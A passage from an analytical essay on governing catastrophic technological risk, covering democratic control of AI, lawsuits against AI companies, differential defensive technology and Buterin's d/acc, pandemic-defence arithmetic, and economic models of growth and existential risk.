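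An elected parliament and national governments passed the Act, but appointed officials enforce it. The Act also largely exempts research and testing done before a model goes on the market, so European citizens have more say over what companies may sell than over what they may create.

In Britain, a parliamentary committee has called for an AI bill and a dedicated regulator, according to Mondaq's *What Should AI Regulation Look Like*. A backbencher has also introduced an Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, but backbenchers' bills seldom become law without government support.

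On 12 November 2026, Public Citizen and three other nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. In the complaint, they cite cyberattacks by AI systems and company leaders' warnings that AI could destroy civilisation.

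The groups rely on California's unfair competition law. Private plaintiffs can use it only if they have lost money or property, which is probably why the groups emphasise that they had to divert resources from other work. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that they also accuse the companies of creating a public nuisance. Tom's Guide's *A lawsuit could force OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to stop building* notes that nothing changes for users of existing chatbots for now.

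Elected officials are bringing similar cases. In September Florida's attorney general asked a judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. After the filing, OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The request was still pending in November. Eight other states want a court to stop the company from developing self-improving AI unless it can ensure the models are aligned with human values.

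A lawsuit lets outsiders challenge a company when legislators have not acted, but it does not let the public decide. A judge would apply laws written without superintelligence in mind, and the nonprofit plaintiffs are not accountable to voters. The November 2026 midterm elections may matter more, because the Democrats who won control of Congress say AI needs regulation.

### Secrecy, speed and mistakes

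A jury cannot easily judge a weapon that the government is trying to hide. Telling 100 jurors about the bomb would have been a serious risk in 1945. But Stalin learned about it through his spies at Los Alamos, even though the Manhattan Project's secrecy kept most members of Congress from knowing. Jurors could also weigh the purpose and estimated risk of a test without seeing the weapon's design.

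Assemblies are also slow. The EU panel took three months, but a laboratory accident or an escaped AI system might require a response within hours. Xiyue (2026), in *What an AI Citizens' Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, proposes dividing the work. An assembly would decide beforehand how much risk society should accept and what officials may do in an emergency. Experts would diagnose the problem, and officials would respond within those limits. An assembly would then review whether the officials had acted properly.

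Limits set in advance would have suited the Trinity test, since physicists recognised the danger three years before it. They might not fit a danger that nobody has foreseen, and officials may exceed them in an emergency and keep the extra powers afterwards. A permanent assembly, which the University of Edinburgh's *Citizens' assembly key to giving public a voice on AI* recommends for Britain, could at least start work without months of recruitment. AI could help more people to take part, but *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* (Weinberg, 2026) argues that democratic institutions do not yet have the capacity to govern such tools well.

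The public can also be too cautious. Germany's decision to close its nuclear power stations was popular in 2011, but the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha later estimated that it caused about 1,100 extra deaths a year, mainly because of increased air pollution from coal plants. Voters can reverse such a policy, though not the deaths it caused, whereas human extinction would be permanent. Public vetoes therefore make most sense for the few experiments that could cause irreversible harm on a vast scale, and much less sense for new technology in general.

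### Rivals and Runciman's objection

A democratic vote does not bind a dictatorship. Kemp's jury might well have said yes in 1942, when the Allies feared a German bomb, and President Trump's refusal to slow AI development rests on similar reasoning. Democratic control reduces risk most when the country that votes is well ahead of its rivals, or when the danger comes from its own experiments. Otherwise the country also needs an agreement with its rivals, though a clear public mandate might help its government seek one.

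The political theorist David Runciman is more pessimistic. *[Review and notes] How Democracy Ends* quotes his claim that "democracy cannot control existential risk" and summarises his reasons. He thinks democracies respond to what voters notice, while the gravest dangers grow when people aren't paying attention. Climate change is too diffuse for many people to feel clearly, and the mass movement against nuclear weapons shrank although the weapons remained. He also cites Bostrom's doubt that democracies can act decisively before a danger is obvious.

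The history of nuclear testing partly supports him. In the 1950s scientists and campaigners made fallout a political issue, and public pressure helped bring about the partial test ban of 1963. Voters noticed the danger long before it killed a large share of humanity, but they had already seen Hiroshima, and scientists could measure radioactive strontium in children's teeth. A new pathogen or AI system might come without comparable warning.

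Runciman's reasons show that elections are a weak defence against unfamiliar dangers, but not that other systems do better. Soviet leaders had no voters to distract them, and they secretly produced smallpox as a weapon. Runciman still prefers democracy to rule by experts or authoritarians. He points out that knowledgeable people have cognitive biases too, and he thinks democracy's unpredictable changes of direction help stop a bad political order from becoming permanent.

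## The case for building defensive technology first

A citizens' assembly or a global authority can protect people only if it recognises a danger and decides well how to respond. An air filter works even if nobody knows what is in the air. Supporters of defensive technology want protections like this in place before the dangers appear, so that less depends on governments and voters noticing a danger in time.

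In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) named this idea differential technological development. He thought it was probably impossible to stop a technology with large commercial potential, because no ban would be fully effective. An imperfect ban may be good enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but a single breach of a ban on destructive machines that copy themselves could be fatal. Governments and funders can still influence how fast technologies develop, and in what order. In biotechnology, Bostrom wanted them to speed up vaccines, antiviral drugs, protective gear and sensors, and to delay biological weapons for as long as possible.

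### Why the order matters

The order of inventions matters even if every possible technology eventually arrives. Suppose that an easy way to make a pandemic virus will appear in 2040 and a reliable defence in 2050, and that each year in between carries a 5 per cent chance of devastation. The chance of devastation before the defence arrives is about 40 per cent. If researchers bring the defence forward to 2042, the chance falls to about 10 per cent. Delaying the method for making the virus by eight years would have the same effect.

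In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If vaccines had come first, they might have prevented the epidemics that European ships brought to the Americas.

His survey of past bans suggests where this approach is most useful. Bans tend to work when a technology needs large, visible plants, when few people want it, or when one authority makes the decision. They tend to fail when people can develop the technology cheaply in small, hidden places, as is likely with Type 1 technologies, which would let a few people cause mass destruction.

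Starting a useful project is also easier than preventing a harmful one. One laboratory can mistakenly run a dangerous experiment that all the others have rejected, and one scientist can reveal a secret that all the others have kept. But a useful project also needs only one supporter. If ten funders each have an 80 per cent chance of wrongly rejecting a new vaccine, there is still an 89 per cent chance that at least one will pay for it.

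### Safer versions, defences and substitutes

*Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes three kinds of technology that reduce the risk from another technology. Some of the examples below are Sandberg's.

| Kind | How it lowers the risk | Climate example | Biology example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety technology | Changes the risky technology itself | Carbon capture at a coal power station | Software that helps DNA suppliers spot dangerous orders |
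| Defensive technology | Limits the harm without changing the risky technology | Sea walls | Vaccines and air filters |
| Substitute technology | Provides the same benefit with less risk | Solar power | Animal vaccines that cannot spread by themselves, in place of ones that can |

A safety technology works only if the people who control the risky technology use it properly. In the 1960s the United States began fitting nuclear weapons with electronic locks to prevent unauthorised use. According to Sandberg, the armed forces resented the locks and may have set the codes to a row of zeros. A defence doesn't need the attacker's cooperation, and a good substitute for the risky technology can win customers who don't care about the risk.

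Solar power is the best evidence that deliberate effort can change which technologies develop first and how fast. Governments and researchers supported it for decades while it was too expensive to compete with fossil fuels. The price of a solar module has fallen by about 20 per cent with each doubling of the total number shipped, so ten doublings cut it by almost 90 per cent. Solar power also arrived long after coal, which fits the claim in the working paper *Differential technology development* (2022) that such efforts can still help late in the spread of a harmful technology. But a late substitute doesn't undo the damage already done, and it would come too late for a technology that could kill billions in its first year.

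### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, added a political condition to Bostrom's principle. In a 2023 essay he proposed "d/acc", which stands for decentralised and democratic, differential defensive acceleration. The aim is to speed up technologies that favour defence over attack and do not give more power to a central authority. Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, discusses four kinds of defence:

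- Physical defence helps people survive when large systems fail. Solar panels and batteries, for example, can keep a house supplied when the grid is down.
- Biological defence includes air filters, virus detectors and vaccines that any well-equipped hospital could make from published instructions.
- Cyber defence includes secure hardware and formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program does what its specification requires.
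- Informational defence helps people to judge claims without relying on an official arbiter. One example is Community Notes, a system on the social network X that publishes a correction when users who normally disagree both find it helpful.

Bostrom's 2002 list of technologies worth promoting included surveillance, since it makes necessary rules easier to enforce. Buterin rejects such protection when it requires a powerful central authority, which may itself be the source of danger. He points to Covid, which may have come from government-funded research, and to the World Health Organization's long delay in acknowledging that the virus was airborne. He also thinks free societies do best when defence is easy, because when attack is easy, people either live with constant danger or accept a protector who may never leave.

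In a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said he took seriously both the fear that AI might kill everyone and the fear that an organisation created to prevent this might become an inescapable world government. This may explain why the 2023 essay won praise both from people who wanted to speed up AI and from people who wanted to slow it down.

Making these tools is harder to decentralise than using them. A household can run a solar panel alone, but only a large industrial supply chain can make one. Vaccines need factories and trials, and somebody has to decide whether they are safe. Buterin's condition of decentralisation is easiest to meet for software and published designs, which anyone can copy.

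### Liability and a temporary pause

The criticism Buterin found most compelling was that d/acc might be too slow. If superintelligent AI (AI far more capable than any human) were only about five years away, there might not be time to build the defences, so governments would also have to slow down the dangerous technology. His January 2025 essay offered two ways to do that.

The first is legal liability for the harm AI causes. Buterin would start with users, because they decide what an AI system does. He would extend liability to the companies that build or offer the system, because many users could not pay for a catastrophe. He also suggests making people liable if an AI system hacks their equipment and uses it to do catastrophic harm. A laboratory with a DNA synthesiser would then have a financial reason to secure it against hackers. But a company can lose no more than it owns, so liability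 gives it too little reason to avoid a small chance of killing a billion people. Armies would also usually escape liability, and Buterin thinks they are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

The second, which he would support only if liability were not enough, is the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three major international bodies, at least one with no military ties. The signatures would work for all such chips or none, so no government could quietly exempt its own army.

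This would give any one of the three bodies the power to stop most of the world's AI, which is a lot of central authority for a decentralised programme. AI could also be stopped by accident. If each body failed to sign in one week out of a thousand, the chance of an unintended stop would be 14 per cent a year, unless the chips allowed a grace period.

A pause would also become less effective over time. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, developers could make up for a 90 per cent cut in computing power in about two years, although the cut would also slow their research. Buterin accepts that both measures are stopgaps, since what needs a supercomputer today may run on a laptop five years later, and he wants to use the time to build defences.

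Buterin returned to the subject in July 2025, in a response to *AI 2027*, a forecast that includes a scenario in which AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. He objected that the forecast assumed enormous progress by the attacker while everyone else's defences stayed roughly the same. That November, an Ethereum conference in Argentina gave d/acc a full day, according to the cryptocurrency wallet company imToken (2025).

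### Defending against a new pathogen

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 that might have been five times worse than Covid. Sewage monitoring has helped to stop two earlier outbreaks. This time, pocket devices detect the virus in the air, buildings filter it out, and 60 per cent of people wear a mask when their device beeps and stay at home if they test positive. The disease disappears within two months.

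Whether that could happen depends on the reproduction number, *R*, which is the average number of people each infected person infects. An outbreak grows if *R* is above 1 and shrinks if it is below 1. The table starts with an *R* of 3 and uses invented but moderate effects.

| Measure | Assumed effect | *R* with this measure alone | *R* with this and all those above it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, so that infected people can stay at home | Prevents 20% of infections | 2.4 | 2.4 |
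| Cleaner indoor air | Prevents 40% | 1.8 | 1.44 |
| Masks | 60% of people wear one that blocks half the virus in each direction | 1.47 | 0.71 |
| Vaccine | 70% of people take one that prevents 80% of infections | 1.32 | 0.31 |

None of the four measures would stop the outbreak alone, but the first three together would. Masks have a large effect because they work both when the infected person breathes out and when the other person breathes in. On average they cut transmission by 30 per cent in each direction, so 0.7 × 0.7, or 49 per cent, of infections still happen. Once the vaccine is available, people could take off their masks and *R* would still be only 0.63.

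Early detection also lets health officials act while fewer people are infected, a benefit the table does not show. Suppose each round of infection takes five days. If officials notice the virus when 100 people have just caught it, and the first three measures start at once, about 240 more people will be infected before the outbreak ends. If they notice 30 days later, 72,900 people will have just caught it, and about 175,000 more will follow.

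The other measures also allow more time for the vaccine. With an *R* of 3, a single case would lead to about 3.5 billion new infections in the twentieth round, on day 100, if enough people remained to infect. Even a vaccine that took only 100 days would come too late if nothing else had slowed the virus.

Real measures would overlap more than this calculation assumes. Filters and masks remove some of the same virus, and a filter does little for two people talking face to face. The starting *R* matters even more. If it were 12, roughly that of measles, all four measures together would reduce it only to 1.24, and the outbreak would keep growing. An attacker could also release a virus in many cities at once, or choose one that spreads for weeks before anyone feels ill.

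### How much of this exists

Sewage monitoring can already detect some known diseases early. In 2022 British scientists testing for polio found the virus in London's sewage before anyone there had reported paralysis, and the health service offered booster vaccines to children aged one to nine. Finding an unknown virus requires metagenomic sequencing, which reads all the genetic material in a sample. This costs more than testing for a known virus, and most routine programmes still test for a list of known pathogens.

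Filters and ventilation, which clean indoor air, are ordinary products. In 2023 an American engineering society published a standard for controlling airborne infection in buildings, but it is voluntary unless a regulator adopts it. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* also recommends far-UVC lamps, whose ultraviolet light kills microbes but barely penetrates human skin. In a room-sized test chamber in 2022, such lamps reduced live airborne bacteria by about 98 per cent. The result is promising, but the test didn't measure how many infections the lamps would prevent in an office or school.

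Good protective masks exist, and the main problem is having enough of them. In early 2020 the United States had about 1 per cent of the 3.5 billion masks that officials thought a severe pandemic would require. It later bought hundreds of millions more. Reusable respirators with replaceable filters would need less storage, because one can last a worker for months.

Britain authorised the first fully tested Covid vaccine 326 days after the virus's genetic sequence was published. In 2021 the G7 countries backed a target of 100 days for future pandemics. Some of the delay has little to do with science. American regulators held a key meeting on the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine almost a month after its trial results were announced, possibly because they had to give at least 15 days' public notice. Support for mRNA vaccines, the type that manufacturers can redesign fastest, has also weakened. In August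 2025 the American government cancelled 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth almost $500 million.

Buterin's scenario therefore depends more on installing and paying for existing technology than on inventing new technology. The main exceptions are his pocket virus detector and a vaccine that hospitals everywhere could make within weeks.

### Who would pay for it?

Buyers usually pay for protection only up to the value they themselves get from it. Suppose an air filter costs a café owner $500 and prevents $2,000 worth of harm from illness, but the owner gets only $200 of that benefit. The owner won't buy it, even though customers and the people they meet would gain far more than it costs. Protection against a pandemic that may never happen is even harder to sell.

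Nielsen (2024) frames the problem as how to align markets and other institutions with differential technological development. Private investment can fund some of this work. In 2024, Entrepreneur First, a company that helps people to found start-ups, launched a programme for defensive technology that offered 12 weeks of living expenses in return for an option to invest $250,000. This kind of funding suits products with paying customers, such as security software, better than a free vaccine design or a stockpile of masks.

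Buterin wants to fund defensive technology without having a government ministry choose the projects. One method he helped develop is quadratic funding, in which a central fund tops up small donations according to how many people give. The formula adds up the square roots of the donations and squares the result. A project receives $10,000 if 100 people give $1 each, but only $100 if one person gives $100.

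This rewards broad support, which can differ from usefulness. Buterin reports complaints that it becomes a popularity contest and neglects the obscure software that better-known projects depend on. One person with 100 fake accounts could also collect the $10,000. Under his newer proposal, deep funding, jurors answer narrower questions, such as which of two projects contributed more to a third. Competing AI models then estimate the answers to the questions the jurors had no time for, and the organisers favour the models whose answers best match the jurors'.

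These methods still need funding. Stockpiles and spare vaccine factories cost billions, so governments will probably have to pay for most of them. *Risk-sensitive innovation* (2024), the published version of Sandbrink and colleagues' paper, also looks to government research budgets, along with philanthropists, for funding.

### Can anyone tell in advance what will protect?

Cremer and Kemp doubt that anyone can reliably predict which technologies will turn out to be protective. Two historical examples give some support to this view. Hiram Maxim, the inventor of the machine gun, said it would make war impossible. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on how surfaces reflect radar because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it to design stealth aircraft.

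Bostrom's metaphor of drawing balls from an urn has the same problem. If the colour of every ball is a complete surprise, nobody can choose to draw the protective ones first. Bostrom suggests imagining that the balls also differ in texture, which gives some clue to their colour.

Sandberg thinks such clues exist when the danger follows from a technology's basic purpose, or when the technology improves gradually. Before anybody had built a nuclear bomb, physicists could tell that it would be far more destructive than a chemical one, because nuclear reactions release so much more energy. Cryptographers know that a powerful quantum computer could break much of today's encryption, so they have developed replacements in advance. The American standards agency approved the first three in 2024.

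The effects of general-purpose technologies are the hardest to predict. In 2002 Bostrom argued for developing superintelligence early because it could help defend against other dangers, such as self-replicating machines. Many AI safety researchers now use the same principle, that protective technology should come first, to argue for developing safety methods before more capable AI. The two arguments differ on which technology provides the protection. The difficulty of prediction is therefore a strong objection to using the principle to rank every technology, but a much weaker objection to buying air filters.

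People can also use the same tool for defence or attack. Software that finds security flaws helps whoever finds them first, and a missile that intercepts warheads may be able to destroy satellites. The forum post *Beyond Defensive Technology* asks whether people could build technologies that work only while someone is using them for defence. Some existing technologies come close, such as masks and ventilation systems, which are hard to use in an attack. Vaccine research, by contrast, may involve growing the pathogen.

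### Defences that upset deterrence

Even a purely defensive weapon can make war more likely. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that a nuclear state with effective missile defence could attack without fearing retaliation. Its rivals might feel pressure to strike before the defence was ready.

An imperfect shield can have a similar effect. Suppose one country can intercept 90 per cent of incoming warheads, and its rival has 1,000. If the rival attacks first, 100 warheads get through. If the country with the shield attacks first and destroys 950 of them on the ground, the rival can fire back only 50, and five get through. The shield is far more useful for starting a war than for surviving a surprise attack, and the rival's generals can work this out too.

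Supporters of defence can avoid some of this danger by choosing what to protect. Interceptors around missile silos discourage a first strike by helping a country to retaliate, while those around cities give the country that has them less reason to fear retaliation. But a system built for one purpose may also serve the other. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty limiting both kinds of missile defence, and the United States withdrew from it in 2002.

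Sharing a defence would also help. A government that secretly vaccinated its own people could release a virus on everyone else, but it would lose that advantage if every country could make the vaccine. This is a strong argument for the open designs that Buterin favours, but it is harder to apply to missile defence. When President Reagan offered to share his planned system with the Soviet Union in 1986, Mikhail Gorbachev doubted the offer, saying that the Americans would not even share dairy equipment.

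### Threats that may have no defence

Bostrom does not think differential development can deal with every vulnerability. A defence may be much harder to develop than the weapon, or the weapon may keep the advantage even when both are as good as they can get. In 2002 he expected destructive self-replicating machines to be easier to build than a system that could stop them. He also warned that vaccines might not keep up with engineered viruses. Australian researchers trying to make a contraceptive for mice had accidentally created a mousepox virus that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half the vaccinated ones.

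If a defence is possible but will arrive later than the weapon, slowing the weapon's development gives people time to build the defence. If no defence is possible, delay only postpones the disaster, unless people use the time to build some other protection, such as the policing or global governance that Bostrom recommends. There may be no defence against nuclear explosions. If anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, people could reduce the deaths from each explosion by living far apart and digging shelters, but they would have to give up cities.

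## The case that growth and openness are the best protection

Nobody has found a way to make a nuclear bomb from glass and a battery, and some writers doubt that anyone will ever find anything like it. Others expect dangerous inventions but think a rich and open society would find an answer to each one in time. Both groups conclude that civilisation does not need a worldwide police force or a global authority, and that creating one could do more harm than good.

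### Is the world friendly?

Under Nielsen's Friendly World Hypothesis, technology is extremely unlikely ever to make the end of civilisation nearly inevitable. This is not the exact opposite of Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, because both could be true if an invention were almost certain to kill a fifth of humanity but no more.

Nielsen implicitly believed in a friendly world for most of his life. On that view, society should pursue science vigorously and ban only particular harmful products, such as leaded petrol, while leaving basic research alone. He now doubts that this can work forever. He thinks many technology enthusiasts treat the friendly world as obvious because it was a sensible assumption when even moderate destruction was very difficult.

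To show how a civilisation could be wrong about this, Nielsen imagines a planet with a carbon dioxide atmosphere and sand made of magnesium grains, each with a thin protective coating. Fire is unknown there, because carbon dioxide smothers it. But a little oxygen and an intense spark could ignite the magnesium, which burns hot enough to take more oxygen from the carbon dioxide, and the fire could spread across the planet. The inhabitants would have no reason to suspect this until they understood the chemistry, and by then anyone could start the fire. Nielsen has checked the chemistry only roughly, and the example does not show that a similar surprise is likely on Earth.

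In a 2018 blog post replying to Bostrom, the economist Robin Hanson questioned warnings from people in the technology industry that guns, germs, planes and computer hacking made it ever easier for small groups to do great damage. He had not seen a data series that showed such a trend for any of them, and he quoted Sandberg, who had also found no strong trend. This is reasonable evidence against a gradual rise in danger, but weaker evidence against a black ball, which might not show up in the data until somebody had used it.

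Hanson also warns that "bad cases make bad law". He can imagine a technology that only a world police force could contain, but also a world police force that ruins civilisation, and he doubts that anyone can reliably weigh one remote disaster against the other. Bostrom said almost nothing about the drawbacks of stronger governance because he considered them well known. Hanson thinks there may be unfamiliar ones too, and would rather make governance work better before giving it more power. The investor Peter Thiel goes further, warning that fear of catastrophe could bring about a tyrannical world government.

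### Knowledge as the general answer

The physicist David Deutsch, in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), argues that people can achieve anything the laws of nature allow, provided they know how. He thinks disasters happen because people don't know enough, so the remedy is to learn faster. He rejects a general rule of caution because the present way of life has unknown dangers too. A society that had halted science in 1900 would have no antibiotics and no way to deflect an asteroid.

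Openness matters to this argument because knowledge grows when people can criticise one another's ideas. Stalin's government backed Trofim Lysenko's false theory of heredity. Geneticists who objected lost their jobs or died in prison, and Soviet biology took decades to recover.

Deutsch's principle implies that a solution to most dangers exists, but not that somebody will find it in time. Openness also helps attackers learn. The newsletter article *AI acceleration* makes a similar case for wealth, arguing that rich countries can solve problems as they arise without perfect foresight. But it does so "assuming adequate governance", which is a large assumption, since Bostrom worries that governance is inadequate.

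Bostrom's argument threatens two values of the Enlightenment, political liberty and technological progress, because free people make dangerous discoveries. One reply is that they also discover the antidotes, and that making more discoveries at once makes a danger and its antidote more likely to appear together. Suppose discoveries are balls in an urn of ten, of which one is a danger and another is its antidote. If people draw one ball at a time, there is a 50 per cent chance that the danger comes out before the antidote. If they draw five at a time, the chance falls to 28 per cent. But with 1,000 balls, drawing ten at a time reduces it only to 49.5 per cent.

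Speed is a better argument for growth than breadth. If the antidote comes 20 discoveries after the danger, a society that makes two discoveries a year is exposed for ten years, and one that makes four is exposed for five. This assumes that every danger has an antidote and that people can use it as soon as they discover it. The second assumption may not hold for vaccines, because faster research doesn't necessarily speed up the building of factories.

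### A model of growth and risk

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, turn the argument about speed into an economic model. It concerns existential catastrophe, not civilisational devastation. Its central equation is:

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β

- δ is the hazard rate, or the risk of catastrophe per year.
- A is the level of technology, measured by how much people could consume if they gave up nothing for safety.
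- x is the share of that amount they actually consume. They give up the rest for safety, either by spending it on protection or by banning risky products.
- α is how strongly technology raises the risk. If α is 1, doubling A doubles the risk.
- β is how strongly restraint lowers it. If β is 2, halving x cuts the risk to a quarter.
- δ̄ is a constant that sets the overall scale.

If X is the hazard rate added up over all future years, the chance of never having a catastrophe is e^(−X).

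Suppose α is 1, β is 2, the yearly risk is 0.2 per cent, and people spend nothing on safety. Then technology doubles. If they consume everything they can, the risk rises to 0.4 per cent. If they keep their old standard of living and spend the whole gain on safety, it falls to 0.1 per cent. If they consume 60 per cent of what is now possible, they are 20 per cent richer than before and the risk still falls, to about 0.14 per cent. People can become both richer and safer in this way only because β is larger than α. If β were smaller, they could keep the risk from rising only by consuming less and less as technology improved.

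Richer people choose more safety because an extra dollar matters less to them and they have more to lose if civilisation ends. In the model, γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. With γ at 1.5, doubling people's consumption makes an extra dollar worth about 65 per cent less to them. A society therefore accepts dangerous technologies while it is poor and gives up more and more to control them as it gets richer. Risk rises and then falls, a pattern known as a Kuznets curve, which economists have also proposed for pollution.

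Long-run survival is possible in the model only if γ is above 1. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think the evidence suggests that it is. If γ is below 1, the yearly risk never approaches zero, so catastrophe is eventually certain. If it is exactly 1, the risk falls too slowly to prevent catastrophe.

In their worked example, the yearly risk is about 0.1 per cent today, peaks at a little under 0.2 per cent in about 25 years, and then falls. Humanity has about a 65 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe for good. Jumping ten years ahead in technology would raise that chance by only 0.7 percentage points, because it removes ten years of fairly low risk. Halving the yearly risk for the next 20 years, with growth unchanged, would raise it slightly more.

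Trammell and Aschenbrenner's formulas also imply that, in the long run, the risk takes more than 170 years to halve. Consumption keeps growing, by about 0.8 per cent a year instead of 2 per cent, but the share of potential consumption that people give up for safety approaches 100 per cent. They say growth helps largely because it "hastens the day when regulation is severe", so their argument gives little support to leaving technology alone.

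### When faster growth helps and when it hurts

A simpler example shows how much depends on where the danger and the safety come from. At normal speed, the world faces a yearly risk of catastrophe of 0.1 per cent for 60 years, then 0.5 per cent for 40 years, and is safe after that. The last two rows of the table replace these yearly risks with ten dangerous experiments, each with a 2.6 per cent chance of catastrophe at normal speed.

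| Assumption | Total risk at normal speed | Total risk at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| Safety comes from wealth and technology, so it arrives in half the time | 23% | 12% |
| Safety comes from institutions that take 100 years to build at either speed | 23% | 32% |
| Danger comes from the experiments, which are equally risky at either speed | 23% | 23% |
| Danger comes from the experiments, and rushing doubles the risk of each | 23% | 41% |

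The first two rows show what Trammell and Aschenbrenner call state risk, which comes from living with a technology. Faster growth shortens the exposure if safety keeps pace, but otherwise makes the dangerous period start sooner and last longer. The last two rows show transition risk, which comes from developing new technology, as in Bostrom's urn. Good policy can make speed less dangerous here too, because some protections cover many experiments at once. For example, monitoring sewage for new diseases costs the same however many laboratories might cause an outbreak.

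Stopping for ever at a risk of 0.1 per cent a year would also end in catastrophe, but the total risk would take about 260 years to reach 23 per cent. A commenter in the forum discussion *leopold aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth* argues that stagnation might be better if the world is still at the foot of a very high "risk mountain". A temporary pause is easier to justify, because ten extra years at 0.1 per cent add about one percentage point of risk. The pause would lower the total risk if people used it to shorten the 0.5 per cent period by more than two years.

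*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models such a pause for AI. In the model, 18 months of development at full speed carries a 75 per cent chance of losing control of AI. The risk falls to 8 per cent if a company first puts all its computing power into safety research and then follows the original development schedule. Because its computing power quadruples every year, a company that starts a year late needs only an eighth of it, instead of half, to keep to that schedule, and can use the rest for safety. However, the inputs are forecasters' judgements, and Gan acknowledges that nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger.

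### Jones's more cautious model

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should use an AI that makes everyone richer but might kill everyone. In his main example, consumption grows by 10 per cent a year and the risk of extinction is 1 per cent a year. People can stop whenever they like, keep what they have gained and face no further risk. They should stop when:

v(c) = g / δ

Here *c* is consumption per person, *g* is the growth rate with AI, and δ is the yearly risk of extinction. *v(c)* is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 in the United States, where a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000 a year. With *g* at 10 per cent and δ at 1 per cent, people should continue until a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

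| How fast extra consumption loses value | Years of AI use | Rise in consumption | Total extinction risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| γ = 1 | 40 | 55-fold | 33% |
| γ = 2 | 4.5 | 57% | 4% |

If the yearly risk were 2 per cent, people should not use the AI at all in either case, because *g*/δ would be 5, which is less than the 6 that a year of life is already worth. But Jones finds that a much larger risk might be worth taking if AI also helped people live longer, because they would then be risking years of life to gain more of them.

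A high γ is a reason for caution in Jones's model, because extra wealth is worth little to people who are already rich, but it makes growth safer in Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, because rich people would rather buy safety. The models reach different conclusions mainly because Jones assumes that stopping growth is safe. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticise that assumption in a revised version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, and conclude that the growth rate that minimises risk is usually positive and may be high. In a passage quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), they nevertheless accept that faster growth can increase transition risk.

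### Would rich societies pay for safety, and cooperate?

Trammell and Aschenbrenner assume that society chooses the best level of safety, given how much it cares about the future. They accept that faster growth could raise total risk if policy were bad enough for long enough.

Some evidence supports their assumption. Spending on health has taken up a growing share of national income, and research on alternative energy has risen sharply, as *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) points out. During the Covid pandemic, the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent, according to Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*

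But in most of the scenarios Jones examines, it would be worth spending at least 1 per cent of GDP a year on reducing the risk from AI, even if future generations counted for nothing. Toby Ord estimated that the world spent about $100 million in 2020 specifically on reducing existential risk, or roughly 0.0001 per cent of its output. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think this greatly understates the effort because it omits spending on regulation and on measures that also prevent smaller disasters, but the gap between Ord's estimate and 1 per cent is still very large.

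Rivalry could also stop wealth from making the world safer. The researcher Carl Shulman raised this objection to Aschenbrenner's first draft in the online discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, arguing that a country may build dangerous weapons because it fears conquest, however rich it is. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) likewise warns that a lack of coordination could keep risk from falling. Growth could help governments pay for a treaty or an inspection system, but they would still have to agree on one. The growth argument therefore relies on some of the cooperation that Bostrom thinks the world lacks.

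### How much does a good record prove?

The strongest reply to the optimists is that past inventions are a poor guide to future ones. Admiral William Leahy, the chief of staff to two American presidents, predicted that the atomic bomb would never go off, and said he spoke as an expert in explosives. But his expertise was in explosives that did not work by splitting atoms.

Even if future inventions resemble past ones, a good record does not rule out a serious risk. Suppose people have made 1,000 major inventions without a black ball. If one invention in 333 were a black ball, there would still be a 5 per cent chance of such a record, so statisticians would not normally rule that rate out. At that rate, the next 1,000 inventions would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one black ball.

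Survivorship further weakens the record as evidence, because people can only look back on a past in which humanity did not go extinct, whatever the true risk was. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom called this effect the "anthropic shadow" in 2010. Suppose someone thinks the yearly risk of extinction since 1945 is equally likely to have been 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of surviving 80 years is 92 per cent in the first case and 45 per cent in the second. By ordinary reasoning, survival should raise their confidence in the lower risk from 50 to 67 per cent. Philosophers disagree about how to correct for survivorship, but on the strictest view confidence should stay at 50 per cent.

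The problem is much smaller for civilisational devastation. A disaster that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave 85 per cent alive to record it, so the absence of one since 1945 is real evidence that the technologies of that period were not extremely dangerous. We can infer little from it about technologies that nobody has invented yet.

### What evidence would count?

Nielsen doubts that anyone can test the vulnerable world hypothesis in the usual way, because it concerns every technology people might ever invent. Inventing a cheap way to destroy civilisation could refute the friendly world hypothesis, but nobody would be left to benefit from the result. Less direct evidence could still make either hypothesis more or less plausible.

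| Question | Evidence for relying on growth and openness | Evidence for a deliberate stabiliser |
|---|---|---|
| Are small groups becoming more dangerous? | The damage they can do for a given cost stays flat as technology spreads | It rises, or amateurs begin to complete steps that once needed experts |
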